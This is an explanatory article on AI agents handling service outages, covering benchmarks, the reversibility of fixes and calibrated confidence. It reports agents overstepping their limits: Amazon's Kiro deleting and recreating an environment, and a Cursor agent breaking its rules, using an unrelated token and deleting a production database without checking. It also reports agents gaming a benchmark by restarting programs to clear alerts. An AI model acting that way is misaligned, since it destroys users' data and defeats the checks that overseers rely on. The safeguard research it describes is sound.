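In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to the newspaper's four sources, as summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejected the story and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

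These accounts are compatible on the main point, since the newspaper's sources describe how the agent chose its action and Amazon explains why nothing prevented it. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer working with it had broader permissions. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving its length. The company's accounts of AI's role in its incidents have also shifted. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents for a later meeting named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference to AI was gone by the time of the meeting.

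Deleting and recreating an environment can be a reasonable fix if engineers keep a complete description of it in code and store the data elsewhere. But once the old environment is gone, service can't be restored until the new one is built. A more cautious agent would build the new environment first, move traffic to it and delete the old one days later. It's unclear from Amazon's public account whether Kiro could have done this.

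### PocketOS and the wrong volume

Both the customer and the hosting company have confirmed a third deletion. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume.

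The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, without realising that it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. As at GitLab, the deletion hit an unintended target, and checking what the volume contained would have taken very little time.

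Crane's most recent usable backup seemed to be three months old, because the hosting company, Railway, kept newer ones in the same volume as the data. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the deletion and reports that the company later recovered all the data. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API.

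### Judging how far a fix can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an agent's action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. GitLab had no complete record of its data from just before the deletion. PocketOS had to wait for Railway to recover its volume. Knight's trades had already reached other firms.

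During an outage, speed matters as well, and so does whether the undo will still work while the service is broken. Before applying a fix, an agent should ask:

1. Does an undo exist, and has anyone tested it?
2. How long does it take?
3. What does the service lose in the meantime?
4. Will any effects leave the system, such as emails, payments or trades?
5. Has someone recorded the earlier state, and stored it where the fix can't reach it?
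6. Does the undo depend on the part that is failing?

The table applies these questions to eight common actions. A database failover makes the standby the live server, and a schema change alters the structure of a database's tables. The times are rough and apply when engineers have prepared for the action.

| Action | How to undo it | Time to undo | What may stay lost | What can block the undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
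| Feature switch | Switch it back | Seconds to minutes | Effects of the code while it was on, such as emails sent | The failing service distributes the settings |
| Added capacity | Remove the extra copies | Minutes | The cost of the machines | The load has grown to need them |
| Drain | Send the traffic back | Minutes | Requests cut off midway | The original location has empty caches |
| Restart | No undo, though it can be repeated | None | Unfinished work and evidence in memory | The program needs another service that is down |
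| Rollback | Reinstall the newer version | Minutes to an hour | Data that the old version misread or overwrote | The release system runs on the failing service |
| Database failover | Resynchronise the servers and switch back | Minutes to hours | Changes the standby hadn't yet received | Both servers have accepted different changes |
| Schema change | Reverse it and restore any dropped data | Minutes to days | Dropped data that nobody saved | New code relies on the new structure |
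| Deletion | Restore a backup | Hours to days | Everything since the backup | The backup failed or was deleted too |

Researchers disagree on how to rate these actions. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores how easily each type of action can be reversed, from 0 to 1, using 30 past recoveries that the researchers labelled by hand. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90, draining traffic 0.20 and restarting 0.10. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) treats a restart as safe to repeat. That is true of many programs, but a restart doesn't bring back what was in memory. The low score for draining traffic is harder to explain, because engineers can usually send the traffic back.

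Waghmare and Sufi had the same difficulty with 536 tools that agents can use. Their draft rated 115 tools as irreversible, out of the 203 that change anything. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. A company therefore has to rate actions on its own systems, where it can check those assumptions.

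Undoing an action can also become more harmful with time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change. A merge that compared the versions kept the later change, but it stopped and left the file alone when both edits affected the same line. Similarly, when the agent created a database table and another user added a row, deleting the table restored the database to its earlier state but destroyed the new row.

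### The extra cost of an irreversible fix

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described another cost of irreversible acts in 1974. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a wild valley. If it builds now, it can't act on anything it later learns about the valley's value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against building now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

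The same cost can arise at the online shop. Suppose its checkout is stuck and the agent is 90% sure that a corrupted batch of orders is to blame. Deleting the batch would end the outage in 5 minutes if the agent is right, but would destroy $60,000 worth of good orders if it is wrong. An engineer would take 25 minutes. The threshold from the formula is 75%, so the agent should apparently delete the batch. But a scan that is already running will show for certain in five minutes whether the batch is corrupted. At $1,000 a minute, the average costs are:

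- delete now: 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $85,000 = $13,000
- wait for the scan, then decide: 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $25,000 = $11,500
- leave it to the engineer: $25,000

Deleting now is much better than leaving the fix to the engineer, but worse than waiting for the scan. When the agent can wait, its threshold for deleting rises from 75% to 92%. H is still $60,000, but deleting now also means acting without the scan's result.

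The agent could instead move the batch to another directory at once and put the orders back if the scan clears them. If the move costs $2,000 when the diagnosis is wrong, the average cost is 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $27,000, or $7,200, which makes this the cheapest option. Moving files within a disk is usually as quick as deleting them. If GitLab's engineer had renamed the directory instead of deleting it, the same slip would probably have taken the site down but left the data in place.

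Keeping the choice open helps only if useful information will arrive in time. Waiting can also do permanent damage. If the corrupted batch is overwriting good orders, the shop permanently loses more data each minute the agent waits, and the agent has to weigh that loss against what the deletion would destroy.

### Undo for operators

In 2003 the computer scientists Aaron Brown and David Patterson described an email server that let its operators undo mistakes. The server recorded what users did, such as receiving, moving or deleting messages. After a mistake, an operator could rewind the stored mail to an earlier time and repair the fault. The server then replayed the users' actions on the repaired system, so they kept the work they had done since that time.

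GitLab used a snapshot to restore its database to its state at 17:20, but it had no way to replay the next six hours. It had not been archiving the database's log of changes, which can be used for this.

Replaying can't change what people have already seen. If a user read an infected message before the rewind and the repaired server then blocked it, the message would seem to vanish. Brown and Patterson's server could leave a note explaining why it was missing. The note is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect that can't be fully reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines such actions as ones that produce an acceptable state, though not one identical to the earlier state. A refund is another example, since the customer gets the money back but has been without it for a few days.

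*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. RAC retries, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, cancels the earlier bookings. It uses a log of every tool call and a list that pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as booking with cancelling. Ordinary code controls the order of the cancellations, so the language model doesn't have to plan them.

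RAC treats a tool with no known reversal as having no side effects, a simplification that Perera and colleagues acknowledge. This would be dangerous for an operations agent, because a deletion often has no reversal and RAC would treat it as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's software does the opposite, treating any unrecognised call as irreversible and asking a human. That will interrupt people more often, but an unnecessary question does much less harm than a lost database.

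### Restricting agents to actions they can reverse

Other designs limit which actions an agent can request. Bindschaedler's system offers seven, including restarts, drains, limits on incoming requests and configuration rollbacks. Each has a rule for repeating, reversing or compensating for it. A separate program checks every request, carries out the permitted ones and blocks anything irreversible unless a human authorises it.

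Bindschaedler tested this on a small social-network application with deliberately introduced faults. An agent with unrestricted tools did harm in 90% of 30 incidents. When the agent was restricted to the seven actions, it did no harm in another 30. The agent used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the 90% figure may not apply to a modern agent. Bindschaedler also counted a fix as harmful only if it slowed responses or increased errors for over 30 seconds, so a fix that lost data without either effect would have counted as harmless.

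In a harsher simulation, the restricted agent did harm in 24% of incidents, compared with 77% for the unrestricted one. A second agent that reviewed each plan reduced this to 4%. Even a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it, especially in a large system. In records from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service typically affected eight services, and in the worst case 177.

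Cai and colleagues try to account for this spread. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates each proposed fix on a copy of the service and estimates how much damage it would do. It then calculates a score from that damage, as a share of the damage from the worst fix under consideration, and from the action's reversibility:

- score = 1 − share of worst damage × (1 − reversibility)

GuardedAct applies the fix by itself if the score is at least 0.6. A restart passes only when its estimated damage is below about 44% of the worst option's. A configuration rollback scores at least 0.9 however much damage the simulation predicts, so it always passes. If GuardedAct had given Knight's removal of the new code the same rating, it would have approved that rollback on all seven servers, which is why a score for a type of action can't replace a check on what the particular action will do.

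In 500 trials on a test application, GuardedAct reduced the share of healthy services damaged by a fix from 25.6% to 5.2%, and sent 35% of actions to a human. When Cai and colleagues raised the required score from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but recoveries also fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to humans rose from 5% to 80%.

Some agents prepare a way to undo an action before they take it. The security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) can take only reversible actions on its own and must write a script to reverse each one. The network agent in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if the network's health worsens. STRATUS, a research system for cloud services, also undoes fixes that fail. But a saved configuration doesn't help if the change cuts off the device,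 as happened in Microsoft's West US outage.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. By Crane's account, PocketOS's agent broke its rules against running destructive commands without being asked. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single environment. With a staging-only token, the agent could not have deleted the production volume, whatever it concluded about the volume's contents.

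## SREGym: how often AI agents find the cause and fix the fault

The more often an agent is wrong, the more the limits on its permissions matter. Researchers measure how often agents are wrong by building working services, breaking them on purpose and letting agents try to repair them. Real incidents are a poor measure because nobody knows the right answer in advance and each outage happens only once. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 deliberately introduced faults. They scored diagnosis and repair separately, so their results also show how often an agent fixes a fault it has misdiagnosed.

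### How the test works

SREGym runs several complete online services, including a social network, a hotel booking site and a train ticket system, and simulates customers using them. It then inserts a fault. Many of the faults are mistakes in a program's settings, such as a wrong network port, while others are software bugs, overloads or failing disks. The agent has 30 minutes, during which it can read metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system.

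In half the runs, the researchers also added unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself or a short network delay. They picked two at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. Large systems constantly have minor problems like these, and an agent has to distinguish them from the fault that matters.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and what it affected. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The model's judgments matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

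The agent then repairs the system, and the benchmark's software checks that the service has recovered and that the inserted fault is gone. This standard is stricter than in a real outage, where a mitigation only has to restore service. Clark and colleagues chose it because in an older benchmark, ITBench, an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

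### Diagnosis and repair scores

Clark and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and STRATUS, the research system that undoes its failed fixes. Each attempted every problem three times without the disturbances and three times with them. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the runs without disturbances, followed by the figure for the runs with them.

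| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful fix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

With disturbances, the three stronger combinations scored about 10 percentage points lower on diagnosis. Claude Code and Codex still fixed nearly as many faults as they did without disturbances, because an agent that starts with the wrong cause can notice that the failure persists and try something else, but STRATUS with Sonnet dropped 17 points. It often ran out of time, and after a wrong diagnosis it averaged 1.6 repair attempts, compared with 3.8 without disturbances.

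### Fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis

In 270 runs without disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed the fault correctly in 196 and fixed it in 164 of those (83.6%). It misdiagnosed the other 74 but still fixed the fault in 40 of them (54.1%). So about a fifth of its 204 successful fixes followed a wrong diagnosis. For STRATUS with Sonnet, the share was 30%.

When an agent fixed a fault after its diagnosis was marked wrong, it had sometimes recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that usually works for it, as an engineer uses a generic mitigation. Sometimes it had found the real cause after submitting its diagnosis. These figures therefore don't mean that the agents fixed a fifth of the faults by luck. The scoring also counts some partly right answers as wrong. A diagnosis that names the right component and the right effects but the wrong kind of fault gets six yeses and fails, even though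 it may be good enough to choose a repair.

Should a company require a correct diagnosis before its agent acts? Suppose the online shop could somehow tell which of Claude Code's diagnoses were right. As before, a correct fix saves $20,000 compared with leaving the outage to the engineer, and the harm of a wrong fix varies. If each failed run does that harm once, the average results per outage, compared with escalating, are:

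| Harm of a wrong fix | Act on every diagnosis | Act only on right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | saves $14,622 | saves $11,911 |
| $60,000 | saves $444 | saves $5,037 |
| $500,000 | loses $107,111 | loses $47,111 |

When the shop can easily reverse a fix, the requirement does more harm than good, because it blocks 40 useful fixes to prevent 34 cheap failures. It becomes worthwhile when a wrong fix costs more than about $23,500. The agent should leave the $500,000 fix to the engineer even if its diagnosis is correct, because one in six of Claude Code's repairs failed after it had found the cause.

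The calculation makes the agent look better than it is because it leaves out failed attempts, which SREGym doesn't penalize. STRATUS with Sonnet made about two more attempts after a wrong diagnosis than after a right one. Two extra mistakes would cost the shop $4,000 with the easily reversed fix and $120,000 with the fix that costs $60,000 when it is wrong. SREGym also gives no credit for escalating, so an agent has no reason to stop when it is unsure. A real shop also wouldn't know which diagnoses were right. It would have only the agent's stated confidence, which may be badly calibrated.

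### Unfamiliar failures

Clark and colleagues took 34 of their 90 problems from older benchmarks and wrote 43 that resemble them. The other 13 involve faults or combinations of faults that the older benchmarks lack. Without disturbances, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the fix right in 60.8% of runs on the 34 older problems and 28.2% on the 13 with new faults or combinations. Codex's rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4%, and that of STRATUS with Sonnet fell from 63.7% to 17.9%.

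In one of the new problems, a disk returns occasional errors, and the databases that use it crash with the message "input/output error". The three agents never named the disk in their nine attempts without disturbances. They blamed dropped connections, too much customer traffic or an application that handled errors badly. None suggested checking the disk's records, which an engineer would normally do after seeing that message.

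Other new problems are metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone. Each combines a bad setting, such as one that makes programs retry far too often, with a limit on the available processing power or memory. The limit produces no errors, so an agent can find it only by reading the system's configuration. Agents usually found the bad setting, but none explained how the two faults worked together. In one run, an agent noticed a 300-millisecond gap between two services and concluded that someone had added an artificial network delay. It then proposed repairs to a network rule that didn't exist.

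Claude Code fixed the fault in 29 of its 39 runs on the new problems, but it diagnosed the fault correctly in only 15. Eighteen of the 29 fixes followed a wrong diagnosis. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and Claude Code's diagnoses on them improved when the researchers added disturbances, probably by chance. Still, the results suggest that when an agent faces an outage unlike any it has seen, its diagnosis is weak grounds for an irreversible change, but a mitigation that is easy to undo may be worth trying.

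### Stopping at the first anomaly

Many wrong diagnoses in SREGym came from anchoring, or settling on the first plausible cause without examining others. Clark and colleagues found it in every agent they tested. The first anomaly an agent noticed might be one of the added disturbances or an oddity already in the system.

In one problem, the frontend of an online shop was missing a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS noticed that a different program had a low memory limit, blamed the limit and raised it. The program had always had that limit, so the change didn't help. Claude Code focused on the software that collects traces. Neither agent looked at the frontend in any of its runs.

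In another problem, someone had changed a database's password, and a program that used the database kept crashing because it could not log in. Agents often blamed low memory again, even though they had seen that the program could reach the database over the network but couldn't open a session, which points to a login failure. One agent listed the password change as a possible cause several times and still chose memory, as people do when they fixate on a wrong explanation.

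Clark and colleagues believe a human engineer would have pursued several explanations at once, but they didn't test any humans, and the Kegworth pilots considered only one explanation.

A low memory limit can be the real fault. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a SREGym problem in which a program kept running out of memory because its limit was 16 megabytes. The engineers' configuration specified 256, but another piece of software lowered the limit each time the program started. The difference between the two numbers identified the fault. An agent that finds something odd should therefore check whether it was there before the outage.

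### Why agents anchor

An operations agent can't keep all of a large system's data in view at once, so it summarises what it finds, often before it knows which details will matter. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* that this makes the agent's conclusion depend on the order in which it examines the data. An early summary may leave out the decisive clue, and the agent then interprets later evidence in light of its first idea.

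They tested this on ITBench problems by reordering investigations to move from the symptom towards the cause, without adding any information. The share of problems that agents solved in most of their runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. The researchers needed to know the answer to choose the order, so nobody could use this method in a real outage. The new order may also have steered agents to the right component. But the result shows that an agent's diagnosis depends only partly on the evidence it has.

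In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) measured how anchoring relates to accuracy. They gave six open models recorded failures from two small systems, along with a list of alerts and a map of how the components were connected. In some runs the model had to answer immediately, while in others it could look up components step by step. GPT-5 then read about 3,000 of the models' records from the 48,000 runs and marked 16 kinds of reasoning error.

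The models' accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower where GPT-5 found anchoring. Few other errors were as closely linked to a wrong answer. Anchoring may not have caused the wrong answers, because a difficult failure could make a model both anchor and answer incorrectly. The models were also small or old, and even the best is well behind current ones.

### How common anchoring is, and what reduces it

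In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 investigations step by step. Their closest category to anchoring is "anchor lock", in which an agent keeps an early explanation despite later evidence against it. With one agent, they found anchor lock in 28% of failed investigations using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% of those using a Qwen model.

Other errors were more common. In 86% of Sonnet's failures and 62% of Qwen's, the agent misinterpreted a measurement, for example by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it. In 26% of Sonnet's failures and 52% of Qwen's, the agent never compared the data with a healthy period before the incident. One investigation can contain several errors, so these shares overlap.

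Researchers disagree about whether agents struggle more to find evidence or to interpret it. Jha and colleagues found that agents rarely ignored evidence once they had it, and concluded that the main difficulty was finding it. Lu and colleagues also saw agents miss evidence, especially those using Qwen, but agents using Sonnet more often found the evidence and misinterpreted it. Better search may therefore help a weaker model more than a stronger one.

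Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to build a set of defences called DiagGuard. Before an investigation, the agent receives an overview of the available data and a list of checks that agents tend to skip. Before giving its answer, it must reconcile that answer with everything it has found. In one test, a slow disk on a storage machine delayed several services. The unaided agent blamed an advertising service that was always producing errors, while the agent with DiagGuard went on to examine the storage machines and found the right one.

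DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. The agent that improved most had been right only 3.5% of the time. In five runs on 400 incidents, a stronger agent's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, while the cost of the model rose from 9 to 16 cents per incident. At a shop that loses $1,000 a minute, the extra time would matter far more than the extra seven cents. DiagGuard did not significantly reduce misread measurements, which suggests that a checklist helps an agent look in more places but doesn't help it interpret the data.

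Jha and colleagues propose a larger change, in which ordinary software selects the next component to examine and the language model only classifies that component as the source of the fault, affected by it, or healthy. If a classification changes, the software sends the model back to the neighbouring components. For example, if a database runs out of memory during a sale, the model may first label the database as the source, then change the label after finding that the services calling it were sending far more requests than usual. On ITBench problems, this design scored about seven times as high as a standard agent on a measure that requires the right answer in most runs.

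Letting an agent investigate for longer seems to help less. Among the Sonnet investigations that Lu and colleagues studied, the failed ones averaged 38 steps and the successful ones 31. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns on its incident benchmark and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. Riddell and colleagues found that their models usually did better without alerts from traces, which were numerous and often irrelevant. Harder incidents take longer, but an investigation that runs well past the usual length is a reasonable trigger for paging a human.

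### Why the scores differ so much

The best published scores for AI diagnosis range from 9% to 90%, mostly because the tests ask for different things.

| Study | What the AI works from | What counts as right | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Recorded data that it can search | Naming a faulty service | 90.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | A running system that it can search and change | The place, nature and effects of the fault | 72.6% |
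| Artificial Analysis | Logs, configuration and links between components | Naming the responsible component, with a penalty for extra ones | 47% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Alerts already picked out from recorded data | The place and type of fault, within three guesses | 36% on one system, 9% on the other |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result in both of the first two rows. It named a faulty service 90% of the time, but when it also had to explain the fault, it passed 72.6% of the time with Claude Code and 61.5% with STRATUS. In the study by Lu and colleagues, its account of how the fault spread between services scored only 0.67 out of 1, even when it named the right service.

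Which score matters to a company depends on the fix it plans. An agent that will drain or restart a service mainly needs to know which one. Before changing a setting, though, it needs to know what is wrong with that setting, and the 90% figure would greatly overstate how often it does.

The 47% comes from ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis built with IBM from ITBench's problems and launched in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, and every model scored below 50%. In one problem, the correct answer is a network rule that blocks all traffic to a shop's customer-facing program. A model that names the rule but also blames two healthy services loses marks. This penalty makes sense for an agent with permission to act, because it might try to repair the healthy services too.

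The scores in *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) don't belong in the table. *CloudIR-Bench* uses 950 public incident reports from companies such as Microsoft, Google and GitHub. A model reads a short description of each incident and writes a likely cause and remedy, without any logs or metrics. One description contained little more than the fact that Gmail was delivering email late around the world. Nobody could have worked out from it that the cause was a configuration change affecting how Gmail handled traffic.

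Tran and colleagues score each answer by how closely its wording or meaning resembles the engineers' explanation. On the Google Cloud incidents, GPT-4.1's answers scored 81 out of 100 for meaning and 2 for matching phrases. The weakest of the eight models scored 78 for meaning, so the meaning score barely separates good models from poor ones. The researchers warn that an answer can score highly and still name the wrong cause. For example, "a configuration change overloaded the database" closely resembles "a configuration change overloaded the network", but the two faults need different repairs.

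### Later results on SREGym

SREGym's first results came from models that newer ones have surpassed. Devin Oncall later got a perfect score on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

In October 2026, Su and colleagues showed that a much simpler system could diagnose most of an earlier set of 21 SREGym-Lite faults. Ordinary software gathered the evidence and sorted it by component, and a fast model called Jev chose the likely cause from a list. The system passed 80 of 105 diagnoses, or 76.2%, in a median time of 14.6 seconds. Much of this success was due to the software that gathered the evidence. In the memory-limit problem, it had already found the mismatch between 16 and 256 megabytes before Jev chose a cause. The 76.2% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 72.6%, because the faults, the judge and the pass mark were different.

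Su and colleagues ran their system five times on each fault, and it was right every time on 16 faults and wrong every time on the other five. The agents that Jha and colleagues tested were much less consistent. The best of them, using Gemini 3 Flash, solved 89% of problems at least once but only 51% in every run. A company has good reason not to let an agent act if its answers change from run to run, but identical answers aren't proof of a correct diagnosis, because the agent may be repeating the same mistake.

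Even a perfect score on SREGym would leave some doubt about how an agent would perform in production. The benchmark's largest service has 40 components, while big companies run thousands, and its disturbances don't include slow deterioration or partial network failures.

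## Microsoft's LM-PACE: how far an agent's stated confidence can be trusted

A benchmark score shows how often an agent is right on average, but the action threshold applies to the probability that its diagnosis of a particular outage is right. The easiest way to get that probability is to ask the agent. Language models readily give a percentage, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses stated with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

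Take the online shop's $60,000 rollback, which has a threshold of 75%. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence but is right in only 60% of such cases. The average costs are:

- rolling back, by the agent's estimate: 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $85,000 = $13,000
- rolling back, in reality: 0.6 × $5,000 + 0.4 × $85,000 = $37,000
- escalating: $25,000

The agent expects to save $12,000 by acting and loses $12,000 instead. Too little confidence can cost just as much. An agent that states 60% confidence when it is right 90% of the time will escalate for $25,000 when a rollback would have cost $13,000.

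These errors matter only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The overconfident agent is still right to perform the easily reversed rollback, which has a threshold of 9%, and it would still escalate the $500,000 rollback, which has a threshold of 96%.

A constant error is also easy to correct. If an agent's confidence is always 15 points too high, the shop can raise the threshold from 75% to 90%. But real models' errors vary by type of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used models' escalation rates to infer how accurate each model believed it was. GPT-5 mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for individual types of case they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Across all eight models, the estimates were too high in 66% of 304 comparisons.

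### Measuring calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the shop's agent has diagnosed 100 past outages:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |

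The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the diagnoses. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 19 points, which researchers usually write as 0.19. A perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. This agent was right in 57 of the 100 outages, so if it had stated 57% every time, its calibration error would have been 0. But since every diagnosis would have had the same number, the shop couldn't have used it to decide which ones to act on. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

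The average can also hide a large error where it matters most. If an agent states 90% confidence for a fifth of its diagnoses and is right about only half of them, its average error can still be as low as 0.08.

### How LM-PACE works

LM-PACE, a method from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, appears to be the first attempt to produce calibrated confidence for diagnoses of cloud incidents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed it to help on-call engineers decide whether to believe a language model's proposed cause. In one example from their paper, *PACE-LM*, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The model attributed this to outdated firmware, which sounded plausible, but the real cause was a bug in how the operating system grouped processors. At the time, GPT-4 found the right cause in 43.4% of incidents, and older models in 22% to 31%.

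LM-PACE estimates confidence in four steps:

1. It retrieves past incidents with similar descriptions, about 15 on average, along with the causes that engineers recorded.
2. It asks GPT-4 whether those incidents provide enough information to judge the new one. GPT-4 writes several short analyses and answers yes or no after each. The share of yes answers is the evidence score.
3. It asks GPT-4 to rate the proposed cause for accuracy, detail and support from the past incidents. The average rating is the cause score.
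4. It converts the two scores into a probability, using 2,000 other incidents for which it has a label of right or wrong. If proposed causes with similar scores were right 70% of the time, the new one gets a confidence of about 70%.

The evidence score shows how far to trust the cause score. When the evidence was weak, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones. GPT-4 had to write its analysis before scoring the evidence, because when it gave a score directly, it rated most incidents low, however much relevant information it had.

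### What the tests of LM-PACE showed

Zhang and colleagues drew on 98,308 past incidents for retrieval and tested the method on 3,000 others. They applied it to five sets of diagnoses from three models, and compared it with simpler versions of itself:

| Version | Calibration error, GPT-4's diagnoses | Range across all five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cause score alone | 0.261 | 0.261 to 0.459 |
| Cause score, fitted to earlier incidents | 0.157 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
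| Both scores, without fitting | 0.118 | 0.112 to 0.176 |
| Both scores, fitted (LM-PACE) | 0.082 | 0.053 to 0.084 |

In every set, adding the evidence score reduced the error more than fitting the cause score to earlier incidents did.

The comparison leaves out some obvious alternatives, such as asking the model for a percentage or giving every diagnosis the same confidence. GPT-4 was right 43.4% of the time, so stating 43% for every diagnosis would have given a calibration error near 0. Human raters provided better evidence that LM-PACE can distinguish correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. They judged 86% of the GPT-4 diagnoses to which LM-PACE had given at least 80% confidence to be clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. That is about twice GPT-4's overall rate, although a different judge determined the overall rate.

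That other judge was GPT-4 itself. To save human labour, the researchers had it decide whether each proposed cause matched the recorded one. They set the pass mark by comparing its ratings with human ones, but a model that overrates plausible causes might do so both when it estimates confidence and when it marks the answer.

Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so these error rates are out of date. A company could still use the method with a newer model, but it would have to measure the calibration again.

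### Good evidence and right answers

No later study of incident diagnosis seems to have measured calibration error. The closest result is in *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026), which describes a read-only agent that posts diagnoses in a company's incident chat. An early version asked the model for its confidence, but the paper reports, without giving figures, that the answers were "uncalibrated and inconsistent" when the same scenario was repeated.

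They replaced the model's answer with a label that ordinary code calculates. The label depends on how many of the agent's requests for data succeeded and how many other sources, such as past incidents, the agent could draw on. If every request succeeds and at least two other kinds of source are available, the label is "Very High".

In tests with ten deliberately introduced faults, ARGUS named the right cause each time, but graders marked two of its diagnoses as only partly correct. The rule rates confidence in both as "Very High". It gives the lower label "High" to three diagnoses in which some requests failed, though all three were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to judge how reliable the label is, but they show why a company shouldn't read it as a probability.

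The label also can't account for data the agent has no way to request. In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a program couldn't download its software image. A clean-up policy had deleted the image from an Amazon service that ARGUS couldn't access, and nothing in the report showed that the explanation was incomplete.

Other agents show a similar gap between evidence and accuracy. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that has supported several thousand production incidents. It averaged 80% on a score for basing claims on evidence but found the exact cause in only 45% of the scored cases. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another. An evidence score therefore needs to be calibrated against actual outcomes, as in LM-PACE, before an agent compares it with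 a threshold.

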